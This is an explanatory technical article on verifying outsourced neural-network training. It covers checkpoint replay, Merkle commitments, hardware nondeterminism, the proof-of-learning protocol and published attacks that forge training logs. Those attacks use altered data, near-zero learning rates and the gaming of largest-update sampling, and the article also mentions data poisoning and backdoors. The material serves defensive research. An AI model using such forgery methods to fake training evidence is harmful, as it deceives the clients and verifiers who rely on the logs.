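# Verifying that a remote node performed the training work it claims

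## What has to be checked, and why it is hard

Verifiable training is the study of how one party can confirm that another party trained a neural network as agreed. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the long calculation that sets them from examples. Training needs expensive hardware, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs), so many clients pay someone else to do it. The client sends the starting model, the data and a list of settings to a provider, which may be a large cloud company or a stranger's machine on a network that pools spare GPUs. Hours or weeks later, the client receives a file of weights, several billion of them for a mid-sized language model. The client cannot tell by looking at the file how much computing went into it or which data the provider used.

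Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of an education start-up that pays a trainer to adapt Llama-70b, an open language model with 70 billion weights, to its own teaching material. The trainer could add examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that particular prompts set off), or do less training than the start-up paid for. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list the general problem as unsolved in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They wrote that a developer had no way to prove it had done the computation a given model requires. The proposals they reviewed were hard to scale to large models, and forged proofs had defeated some of them.

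Whoever does the checking is the verifier. That may be the client, a committee or a paid third party.

### A training run as a chain of steps

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the provider runs the current model on a batch, which is a small group of examples from the data set. A formula called the loss turns the model's errors on the batch into a single number. The provider then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed. A fixed update rule, the optimizer, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, a very common optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight, so the next step depends on those averages as well as on the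 weights.

The weights and the optimizer's stored values together make up the training state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a step as a function. It takes the weights θ, the optimizer's values s and the batch d, and gives the next state:

(θ′, s′) = F(θ, s, d)

A run is then a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before, and a provider who claims to have done the run is claiming that every step is correct. Liu and Sharma count the steps where the recorded next state differs from the one F gives, and an honest provider's run has none.

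*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) similarly describes what the client wants to verify in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The client knows and trusts the starting weights. It wants to confirm that the provider produced the returned weights by training from them for the agreed number of steps, with the agreed data and settings, and that nobody poisoned the data or tampered with the weights. The agreed settings have to cover everything that affects the outcome, including the order of the batches, the random seeds, the learning rate at each step and the number format, because the provider can choose anything left unspecified in its own favour.

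A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at a given step. Adam's stored values take up twice as much space as the weights, so one checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights in 32-bit numbers takes about 96 gigabytes. A verifier cannot collect thousands of these, so protocols rely on hashes. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. Hashing takes little time compared with training. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the weights and Adam values on an Apple M3 chip took around 15 seconds for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and around 2.5 seconds for a model with 1 billion weights.

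A provider who publishes the hash of a file commits to that file. Anyone who later receives the file can hash it and compare the results, so the provider cannot substitute another file undetected. A Merkle tree extends this to many files. The provider hashes every checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the provider to all the checkpoints. To show that one of 1,024 checkpoints belongs to the tree, the provider supplies that checkpoint and ten other hashes, one for each level, and the verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the published one.

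The root of a Merkle tree fixes what a provider claims, but it does not show that the claim is true. A provider can build a valid tree over a thousand files of random numbers, so somebody still has to check the claim by computation.

### Ways to cheat

Some providers cheat to save compute and others to change what the model does. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried several of the following cheats on real models, and their versions show how small a deviation can be.

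- The provider stops early. It runs 6,000 of 10,000 steps, say, and makes up checkpoints for the rest if anyone is going to ask for them.
- The provider skips batches, or parts of batches. Su and colleagues had their cheating provider process nine of the ten portions that made up each batch, which saves about a tenth of the work in that step.
- The provider computes in an undeclared lower precision. It does the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, which is faster and takes less memory, and stores the results as the 32-bit numbers the client asked for.
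- The provider reuses a stale update, that is, a gradient computed for an earlier version of the model, and presents it as new.
- The provider invents an update without training at all. This is the usual method of free-riders, who join a shared training run to collect the model or the reward.
- The provider alters the data by dropping, swapping or adding examples. In the language-model tests by Su and colleagues the change came to one token (a word or piece of a word) in the input.

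A provider that alters the data usually still does all the work, but wants to produce a different model. Su and colleagues also built a more deliberate attack of this kind. At each attacked step, the provider computes the honest gradient and adds a fraction of a second gradient that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer.

### What a test score can and cannot catch

The obvious check is to test the finished model on a benchmark. This catches crude fraud, such as a file of random numbers submitted as a model. It works badly for the rest of the list, partly because the client would have to do the training itself to learn what score an honest run would have reached.

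Shortened training is hard to detect because the last part of a run improves the model only slightly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to verify that large training runs obey agreed rules, notes that a model's loss improves at best logarithmically with extra computation. A provider who skips the final tenth of the steps therefore loses little accuracy and saves a tenth of the cost.

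Targeted tampering can leave even less of a trace. Su and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-152, for 10,000 steps and compared it with a run in which they attacked ten chosen examples, spending 100 steps on each. All ten attacks changed the model's answer, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. In the same experiment on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, token accuracy rose by 0.024 percentage points.

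Gaps of that size are smaller than the ordinary variation between honest runs. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a smaller classifier of the same family hundreds of times, changing one source of randomness at a time, and found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 points whichever source they changed. If the larger network behaves similarly, the client can't tell from a drop of 0.08 points whether the provider cheated. Cheating can also raise the score above what honest training would have produced, as when a provider secretly trains on the test questions.

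The verifier therefore has to examine the training process, and the direct way to do that is to rerun it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* gives several reasons why a complete rerun is unworkable: it takes as much compute as the original run, the provider may refuse to reveal its data and weights, and the rerun would probably not reproduce the same weights even if everyone was honest.

### Why honest machines disagree

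Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, representable numbers are 8 apart, so 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000. As a result, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the answer depends on which numbers the machine adds first.

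The effect occurs even with ordinary values. Srivastava and colleagues add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two orders. The 32-bit sums differ slightly but fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so after conversion to 16 bits one order gives 23.390625 and the other 23.375.

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and every entry of the result is a long sum. A GPU splits each sum among many threads running at once, then combines their partial sums. The programs that do this, called kernels, divide the work in different ways, and software libraries choose a kernel to suit the shape of the matrices and the hardware. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) stresses that a given kernel with the same settings and input always returns the same bits. It therefore attributes differences in results to a change of kernel,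 not to randomness. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) agrees that a single device typically gives the same result each time, but adds that two GPU designs may use different kernels. It also describes a deeper obstacle, which is that tensor cores, the circuits Nvidia builds for matrix multiplication, round their intermediate results in officially undocumented ways that vary from one chip generation to the next.

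Repeating a computation on the same device usually gives the same result, but not always. Summers and Dinneen found that cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, was nondeterministic by default. The difference in one operation they tested was 0.003%, and turning off the nondeterminism reduced speed by about 15%. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of Nvidia GPU, the runs diverged even with the same software version, the same random seed and cuDNN's deterministic settings turned on.

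A difference in the last digit can noticeably change a model's results. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-weight model that was answering questions, not training. Changes in batch size, GPU count and GPU generation shifted its accuracy by up to nine percentage points. In training, the output of each step is the input of the next, so differences can compound. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in a copy of a small image classifier by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, then trained the original and the copy identically. The two differed in accuracy by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers to the same inputs. In their larger experiment, pairs of finished models that differed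 only through cuDNN's rounding behaviour gave different answers on about 10.5% of the test images, nearly the same figure as for pairs that started from different random weights.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when in a run this sensitivity occurs. They disturbed one of two copies of a network at a chosen moment, then trained both with all other randomness held equal. Changing a single weight at the very start sent the copies to different solutions. The same disturbance had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and halfway through only very large disturbances mattered. The distance between the two sets of weights kept growing, but more slowly than the exponential rate a simple model of chaos predicts.

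Summers and Dinneen give a reason for caution about relying on this to compare runs late in training. When they trained identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let the runs vary, the finished models differed almost as much as if they had varied from the start. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen left the source of variation on for the rest of the run. A verifier with a different GPU is closer to Summers and Dinneen's case, because its rounding differs from the provider's at every step.

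These small differences between honest runs are called numerical drift, and they mean that a verifier cannot rely on simply comparing hashes. The hashes fail to match whether one weight differs by a rounding error or the whole checkpoint is invented. Special operators can prevent drift by fixing the order of every addition, though they run somewhat slower. The same program then gives identical bits on different machines, a property called bitwise reproducibility. Alternatively, the verifier can compare the numbers themselves and accept any difference below a set limit, called the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance leaves less room for cheating but rejects more honest providers. With any tolerance, it helps to compare short stretches of training that start from a shared state, so that drift has little time to build up.

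### Checking a random sample

Short stretches also keep the verifier's computation manageable. The provider divides the run into intervals, saves a checkpoint at each boundary and publishes the Merkle root of all the checkpoints. The verifier then picks some intervals at random and replays them. To replay an interval, it loads the provider's checkpoint from the start of the interval, carries out the declared steps itself and compares its result with the provider's checkpoint at the end.

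Replaying an interval checks only that interval. Suppose a provider skips interval 40, records made-up weights as its endpoint, and trains honestly from there. Interval 41 and every later interval will pass a replay, because each follows correctly from the weights it starts with. To detect the skipped work, the verifier has to replay interval 40.

Let f be the fraction of intervals that are false and q the number the verifier replays. One interval picked at random is honest with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all q picks miss the false ones is about

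(1 − f)^q

If a tenth of the intervals are false, 30 replays miss the cheat with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only one interval in a hundred is false, that probability rises to 0.99^30, or about 74%. Catching this smaller cheat 95% of the time takes 299 replays, the point at which 0.99^q falls to 0.05. Roughly, 95% detection takes 3/f replays, where f is the fraction of intervals that are false, so a cheat one tenth the size takes about ten times as many replays to find.

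The arithmetic is older than the training problem. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, used it for clients who store files with a company they do not trust. If the company has corrupted 1% of a file's blocks, asking about 460 random blocks exposes it more than 99% of the time. The number stays at roughly 460 however large the file is, and the same holds for training: 300 replays are 30% of a run with 1,000 intervals and 0.3% of a run with 100,000. (The formula slightly overstates the risk when the sample is a large share of the whole, because the verifier never draws the same interval twice.)

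Ateniese and colleagues acknowledged that sampling is poor at detecting very small corruptions. They proposed storing the file with an error-correcting code, so that the client could repair damage too small for sampling to detect. Training has no obvious counterpart, because nobody can reconstruct the model that would have resulted if one poisoned step had been computed honestly.

Sampling therefore catches skipped work much more reliably than sabotage. A provider who saves a tenth of the cost by skipping whole intervals has to falsify a tenth of them, and 30 replays will very probably find one. In the ResNet experiment by Su and colleagues, each planted error took 100 of 10,000 steps, or 1%. If the verifier replays single steps, 30 replays will miss such an error about three times in four.

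The formula also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the provider does not know in advance which intervals the verifier will pick, since it could then do honest work on only those. The provider must therefore publish its commitment before anyone draws the sample. The second is that every false interval fails when the verifier replays it, which a tolerance does not guarantee. If a provider trims a little work from every step, all the intervals are false, and a single replay should expose it, provided that the comparison can distinguish the missing work from drift. If replay exposes only a share r of the false intervals, the chance of escape becomes (1 − r·f)^q, and when r is one half the verifier needs twice as many replays. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which recomputes randomly chosen steps in a protected area of a processor, also keeps a separate running total of the deviations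 that its tolerance let through and limits that total.

Protocols for checking training handle these difficulties differently, and four questions help compare them. Who has to be honest for the check to work (for example, most of a committee, one provider among several, or the manufacturer of a chip)? What does the verifier compare, and must the results match bit for bit or only within a tolerance? How much does the check slow the provider's training, how much checkpoint storage does it require, and how much work must the verifier repeat? Which ways of cheating still succeed?

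## Proof-of-learning: keeping a log of training that others can replay

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea of replaying a run from its checkpoints into a protocol. The provider keeps a log while it trains, and anyone who later doubts the run can replay parts of it. The name comes from proof-of-work, the kind of puzzle Bitcoin miners solve to show that they have spent computing power.

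The protocol has two uses. The first is to help an arbiter decide who trained a model that two parties claim, perhaps because one of them stole the file. The real owner can produce a log of the training, while the thief has only the final weights. The second is to let a client check whether each remote worker did its share of the training. A thief needs a believable training history for a finished model, whereas a lazy worker has no finished model and wants to skip part of the training. Most of the paper's security analysis concerns the thief.

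Jia and colleagues set two cost requirements. Let C_T be the provider's cost of training and logging, C_V the verifier's cost of checking, and C_A the cost of any dishonest way to make a log for the same model. Counting both computation and storage, the expected costs should satisfy

C_V ≤ C_T and C_T ≤ C_A

A training log is useful to the client only if checking it takes no more computation than training the model, since otherwise the client might as well train the model itself. Forging a log must also take at least as much computation as training, or a log that passes the check would not be evidence that anyone had done the work.

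### What the provider records

A proof-of-learning has four parts:

- the model's weights, saved every k steps;
- the indices of the examples in every batch, in order;
- signatures of those examples, which are hashes that stop the provider from inventing suitable data afterwards;
- auxiliary information, such as the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the learning rate at each step.

The code published with *Proof-of-Learning* also saves the optimizer's stored values in each checkpoint, since a replay needs them.

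When training ends, the provider encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the result with a timestamp. Encryption prevents a thief from copying the log, and the timestamp shows who published first. A provider with private data can withhold its training examples until the verifier asks for specific ones.

### How the verifier checks the log

The verifier is a party that both sides trust, and it works through the log as follows.

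1. It checks the provider's signature, decrypts the log and tests whether the starting weights are acceptable.
2. For each epoch (one full pass through the data), it measures how far the weights moved from each checkpoint to the next and picks the Q largest movements.
3. For each interval it picked, it checks the examples against their hashes and replays the k logged steps from the checkpoint W_t, which gives its own version of the next checkpoint, W′_{t+k}.
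4. It accepts the interval if the distance between W′_{t+k} and the provider's W_{t+k} is no more than a tolerance δ. A single failure invalidates the whole log.

The first test guards against a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps, logs those steps honestly, and claims that the stolen weights were the random starting point. Networks normally start from random numbers drawn from a known distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a layer's weights with that distribution by finding the largest gap between the share of weights below any given value and the share the distribution predicts. It then gives the probability that random draws from the distribution would produce a gap at least that large. In the experiments, the verifier rejected the starting weights if this probability fell below 1% for any layer.

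The test can detect even a few steps of training. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed it after seven training steps on average, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one, when both were barely better than guessing. One weakness is that the test checks only how the values in a layer are spread, not which weight holds which value. It can also reject honest providers. With 20 independent layers, each tested at the 1% level, about 18% of honest starts would fail on at least one layer. The verifier can use a stricter level to allow for the number of tests, but Jia and colleagues recommended this only where layers depend on one another.

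The rule of replaying the largest steps was a response to a particular spoof. A thief trains a fresh network for a short while, switches to the stolen weights, and fine-tunes them for one epoch. Every step in the resulting log is valid except the switch. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, a verifier that replays 200 random single steps finds the switch with probability 1/390. Replaying the largest step in each epoch takes the same amount of work and finds it every time, because honest steps are small and the switch is about as large as the distance between two unrelated models.

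The provider can predict which intervals the verifier will pick, a drawback that Jia and colleagues acknowledged. A provider who knows Q can make Q honest updates per epoch with a huge learning rate, and the verifier will check only those. Jia and colleagues suggested raising Q, adding random picks, or testing the model's accuracy from time to time. The rule looks even less suitable for outsourced training, because a worker who skips an interval and copies the old weights forward records zero movement, which puts that interval last in the ranking.

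Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), largely the same team, reconsidered the rule for choosing which updates to check in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Checking a subset of updates is as good as checking all of them only if the subset is guaranteed to contain an invalid update whenever there is one anywhere. Selecting updates by size alone does not guarantee this, and they regard how to choose a subset that does as an open problem.

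### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to exceed the numerical drift between an honest run and its replay, and stay well below the distance between models that have nothing to do with each other. To measure the second distance, called d_ref, Jia and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data with different starting weights and batch orders. They then required

largest honest replay error < δ < d_ref

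and reported the replay error divided by d_ref. On this scale, 0 is a perfect replay and a value near 1 means that the replay ended up about as far away as an unrelated model.

The main experiment in *Proof-of-Learning* used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each run took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. The replays had the same starting weights, batches and settings as the originals, so the remaining differences came from numerical drift. The table gives the results for two measures of distance. L1 adds up the absolute differences between the weights, and L2 is the straight-line distance between them.

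| Network and measure | One step | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, L1 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| ResNet-20, L2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, L1 | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |

A replay of the whole ResNet-20 run therefore finished almost as far from the original as a separately trained network would have. The deterministic operations in PyTorch, the software library used for training, removed about 40% of that error, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They made no difference for ResNet-50, probably because its main source of randomness lay elsewhere. Replaying single steps works far better, but it requires the provider to save 78,000 checkpoints.

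Longer intervals need a wider tolerance. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a blog post by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, puts the tolerance at about a hundredth of d_ref. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the honest runs with a checkpoint every 100 steps and measured L2 errors, as fractions of d_ref, of 0.033 on CIFAR-10 and 0.333 on CIFAR-100. A tolerance of 0.01 would reject both honest runs. On CIFAR-100, honest drift over 100 steps covered a third of the distance to an unrelated model, so a tolerance wide enough to accept it would leave a cheat a great deal of room. The code for *Proof-of-Learning*, also with a checkpoint every 100 steps, has a default L2 tolerance of 10, about 14% of the d_ref of 71.4 measured on CIFAR-10.

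The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, setting δ to the average size of a few updates, which seems generous. If the verifier replays single steps, a worker who skips a step and copies the old weights forward is off by exactly the size of the missing update, so the verifier would accept any skipped step whose update was smaller than average.

The verifier has reason to set a generous tolerance, because an honest log must pass every replay. With two replays per epoch for 200 epochs, the verifier makes 400 comparisons. If each honest comparison stays within the tolerance 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the whole log passes only 67% of the time. A fixed tolerance also has to fit the noisiest part of the run. Zhang and colleagues observed that honest errors are usually larger early in training than later, so a tolerance wide enough for the early steps is too loose for the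 late ones. Fang and colleagues traced the fixed tolerance to an assumption that the noise at every step follows the same distribution, independently of the other steps, and called this an oversimplification.

A tolerance also leaves some doubt about which data the provider used. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) took honest logs and built substitutes that left out a chosen training example. At each step, their method tries many batches without that example and keeps the one whose gradient is closest to the original. They could make a valid substitute for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for outliers, so an example that pulls the model in an unusual direction is probably harder to hide. Making a substitute takes work on top of the training, so this matters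 to a client worried about which data was used, and much less to one worried that the provider skipped the work.

### Models that start from existing weights

Many training runs start from a model that somebody else has already trained, and such weights fail the randomness test. Jia and colleagues handled this with a chain of trust. A log that starts from existing weights must come with an earlier published log for those weights, and so on back to a run that started from random weights. The verifier records the logs it has approved, so if one of them appears in a later chain, it only has to look it up.

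The probability that an honest chain of logs passes is the product of the probabilities that each log passes. If each log passes 95% of the time, a chain of ten passes about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues listed long chains among the limits of their scheme. Verifying a chain also requires that the makers of every earlier model kept and published a log.

The problem mostly disappears in outsourced fine-tuning, because the client chose the starting weights and can compare the first checkpoint with its own copy.

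### What a check costs

Training takes E·S steps, where E is the number of epochs and S is the number of steps in each. The verifier replays Q intervals of k steps from each epoch, or E·Q·k steps in all, which is a fraction Q·k/S of the training. The table shows this fraction for the 78,000-step run. The figures in the storage column are based on ResNet-20, whose 270,000 weights take up about 1.1 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, and exclude the optimizer's values.

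| k | Q | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps replayed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 4,000 | 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 | 26% |
| 100 | 2 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 40,000 | 51% |
| 390 | 1 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

The code's default settings, k = 100 and Q = 2, make the verifier repeat half the run. The last row matches the paper's suggestion to save one checkpoint per epoch, which most people do anyway. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that each epoch then has only one interval to choose from, so replaying the largest means replaying the whole run.

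Storage becomes the harder problem for large models. Each checkpoint of an 8-billion-weight model trained with Adam takes up 96 gigabytes, so 780 checkpoints take up about 75 terabytes. The verifier needs all of them to rank the intervals by how far the weights moved. If it picked intervals at random, it could request only the checkpoints at the start and end of each one. Jia and colleagues halved the storage by saving the weights as 16-bit numbers, which added little error. They decided against storing hashes instead of checkpoints, because numerical drift would stop the hashes from matching.

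The verifier also sees much of the training data. The expected share of the examples it has to receive is

1 − (1 − Q·k/S)^E

which comes to 40% for k = 1 and Q = 1, and practically all of the data for every other row in the table. For the provider, on the other hand, the scheme is easy to adopt. It trains exactly as it would have done and only has to save more.

### Why forging a log was supposed to be expensive

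The security argument starts from the noise that makes replay inexact. Jia and colleagues wrote a training step as

W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L(W_t) + z_t

where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and z_t is a small random error from the hardware and software. They assumed that the errors are independent and all follow the same distribution. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. If each error adds h bits, the entropy of the run after T steps is hT, and the number of histories the run could have had is roughly 2^(hT). This is their first theorem: the entropy of training grows linearly with the number of steps. A thief who wants to reproduce the owner's exact log has practically no chance of hitting on the right history.

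The second theorem is that working backwards through training has at least as much entropy as running it forwards. Someone who knows W_t and wants the weights one step earlier faces the same random error, plus any uncertainty about the gradient that produced the step.

Both theorems are about recovering one particular history. A thief can make do with any history that passes the check, and the existence of an enormous number of histories does not make it expensive to find one. For this case Jia and colleagues turned to the cost of inverting a step. Leaving out the noise, the earlier weights have to satisfy

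W_{t−1} = W_t + η∇L(W_{t−1})

The unknown weights appear on both sides of the equation, and no known formula isolates them for deep networks. A numerical solver starts with a guess for W_{t−1}, computes the gradient there, and improves the guess. Computing a gradient is the main work of a training step, so going back one step takes at least as much computation as going forward one. In their tests, the solver needed at least ten times as many gradient computations as training did. They conjectured that inversion by such methods always takes at least as much computation as training, but knew of no way to prove it.

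The thief could still save work by going back in fewer, larger steps. To test this, Jia and colleagues inverted 50 steps of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and repeated the experiment 35 times. With learning rates above 0.0001, the errors soon grew too large to pass. Inverting 50 single steps of the ResNets gave L2 errors of 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on CIFAR-100, many times the honest single-step errors of 0.001 and 0.002. The weights recovered by inversion also failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

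They also considered a thief who trains a new network with an extra loss term that pulls it towards the stolen weights. A verifier would reject that loss, because it contains final weights that an honest provider could not have known at the start. Hiding the pull in the training data also seemed impractical. They argued that gradient methods could not do it, and the gradient-free searches they tried took far more computation than training.

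They proved only that an exact copy of the log is hard to guess, provided the noise behaves as they assumed. Their broader claim, that any forgery takes at least as much computation as honest training, rested on the conjecture and on attacks they had devised themselves. Later in 2021, Zhang and colleagues noted the missing proof and forged logs that passed verification using less computation than honest training. Fang and colleagues then examined what a proof would require. Training can end in many different sets of weights, and one would have to know whether a given set can be reached by only one path, or whether someone who knows the final weights can find a path that takes less computation. Deep learning theorists have not settled that question.

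## How proof-of-learning was spoofed

The weak point in proof-of-learning is the tolerance the verifier allows when it replays training. It accepts an interval if its replay ends within that tolerance of the provider's next checkpoint, even if the replay barely changed the weights. Suppose two consecutive checkpoints are closer together than the tolerance, and the logged data or settings keep the replay from changing the weights much. The replay then ends close to the first checkpoint, and therefore close to the second, so the interval passes although no training led from one to the other. With enough such intervals, a thief can construct a sequence of checkpoints from random starting weights to a stolen model.

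Simple geometry shows how many intervals are enough. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the stolen ones, n the number of intervals and δ the tolerance. If no gap may exceed δ, then n gaps cover a distance of at most nδ, so a trail exists only if

nδ ≥ D

The tolerance has to exceed honest error, which makes it loose enough for a thief to exploit. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured honest errors of up to 0.033 d_ref over 100 steps, where d_ref is the distance between two separately trained models. A run of 78,000 steps has 780 such intervals, so a thief who moved the weights that far in each one could cover about 26 d_ref. If the stolen weights lie about one d_ref from the starting point, the thief needs to move only about a twenty-sixth of the honest error per interval.

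### Altering the data

Zhang and colleagues published the first working spoof in 2021. The threat model in *Proof-of-Learning* gave the adversary full access to the training data, including the ability to change them. Zhang and colleagues used this to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to change how a network responds. Such alterations usually make a classifier give a wrong answer, but here they controlled the gradient.

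Their first attempt failed. The thief trains a fresh network for a while, then alters one batch so that a single step lands on the stolen weights. With about as much computing time as honest training, this left an L2 error of 0.28 d_ref on CIFAR-10, over eight times the honest error. Fang and colleagues could not make it work either. They pointed out that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 continuous ones. (This compares the update with one image. A batch of 128 images has about 393,000 values, so the count alone does not rule the attack out.)

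In the version of the attack that worked, training barely moves the model. The thief spaces the checkpoints evenly between the starting weights and the stolen ones, then alters the images until the model fits them almost perfectly and the gradient nearly vanishes. On CIFAR-10, about ten rounds of alteration cut the loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. The thief also draws starting weights from the required distribution but arranges them to lie near the stolen ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses this because it checks only the distribution of values, not which weight holds each one.

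Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each forged step, one for the update and three for each of ten rounds. Honest training takes 78,000, so the forgery takes less computation if it has fewer than about 2,516 steps. A faster variant alters all the batches in an interval together, but limited GPU memory prevented much of the expected speedup. The table shows how many steps a forged log could have while still passing and taking less time to make than an honest one.

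| Data and network | Batches altered one at a time | Whole interval altered together | Steps in the honest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 | 78,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 | 78,000 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 | 20,200 |

The upper limits come from running times, which is why they differ from 2,516. Below the lower limits, the gaps are too wide for at least one of the four distance measures that Zhang and colleagues tried. They concluded that a verifier cannot detect the spoof by requiring a minimum number of steps. That is reasonable for the ImageNet subset, where a forged log could be almost as long as the real one. But on CIFAR-10, the longest forgery that took less time than training had 6,000 steps, so requiring 78,000 would have made forging slower than training.

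In tests, the attack still took less time than honest training when the thief used a Tesla T4 and the owner a much faster V100. It also worked when the thief's images did not overlap with the owner's, so a verifier could not find the alterations by comparing the two data sets.

### Forging without any training

The first reply came from Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included three of the researchers who had proposed the original protocol. In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, they objected that Zhang and colleagues had let the attacker set the checkpoint interval, which is the verifier's choice. When they shortened the interval from 100 steps to 10, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. They also noticed that the attack paper's errors for honest training were about a tenth of their own, and suspected that Zhang and colleagues had made and checked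 their logs on the same machine. If so, the test was probably harder for the spoof, which counted as a success only when its error was below the honest one.

Their longer paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, explains the failure at short intervals. Software adds small constants to some layers to keep the arithmetic stable, and these keep the gradient from reaching zero even when the model fits an image perfectly. The altered images therefore pass verification only if the tolerance is fairly wide. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used a tolerance of 0.1, which lets a replay end up to a tenth of the way to an unrelated model.

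The blog post ended with the hope that hiding the training data behind hashes would largely solve the problem. In the longer paper, that defense looked much less promising because Fang and colleagues had found an attack that doesn't require manipulating the data. The thief records a learning rate close to zero. The replay multiplies every gradient by that rate, so the weights barely move whatever the batch contains, and the logged data can be random.

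This forgery involves no training. The forger only has to compute the evenly spaced checkpoints, each of which takes at most as much work as one forward pass, which runs the model on a batch without computing the gradient. Computing the gradient takes about as much work as two more forward passes, so honest training over a 100-step interval takes the work of about 300. Fang and colleagues assumed the strictest possible verifier, one that replays every interval, and set the tolerance at 0.008. The forged logs passed on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with errors far below the tolerance.

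They also estimated that the altered-data attack needs much more computation than its inventors had claimed. From timing the published code, they estimated 43 forward passes per round of alteration, or 431 per step with ten rounds. At that rate, the attack would use as much computation as honest training at about 540 steps, too few for it to pass verification on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues reported running times more favourable to the attack, and the difference remains unexplained.

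Fang and colleagues also tested a weakness that Jia and colleagues had acknowledged, which is that the verifier replays only the largest movements. They put five genuine intervals with an oversized learning rate into each epoch and filled the rest with small invented movements. With Q set to 5, the verifier always picked the five genuine intervals, so it never replayed an invented one. The invented intervals would fail a replay, unlike the intervals with the near-zero learning rate.

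### What the proposed repairs stop

Shorter checkpoint intervals defeat the attack that alters images but not the one that uses a near-zero learning rate. They allow a tighter tolerance, but they also give the thief more intervals over which to spread the distance, which is roughly 1 d_ref. On CIFAR-10, the honest error for a single step is about 0.001 d_ref, so 78,000 single-step intervals can cover 78 d_ref, compared with 26 d_ref for intervals of 100 steps. On CIFAR-100, single-step intervals can cover 156 d_ref and 100-step intervals 260 d_ref.

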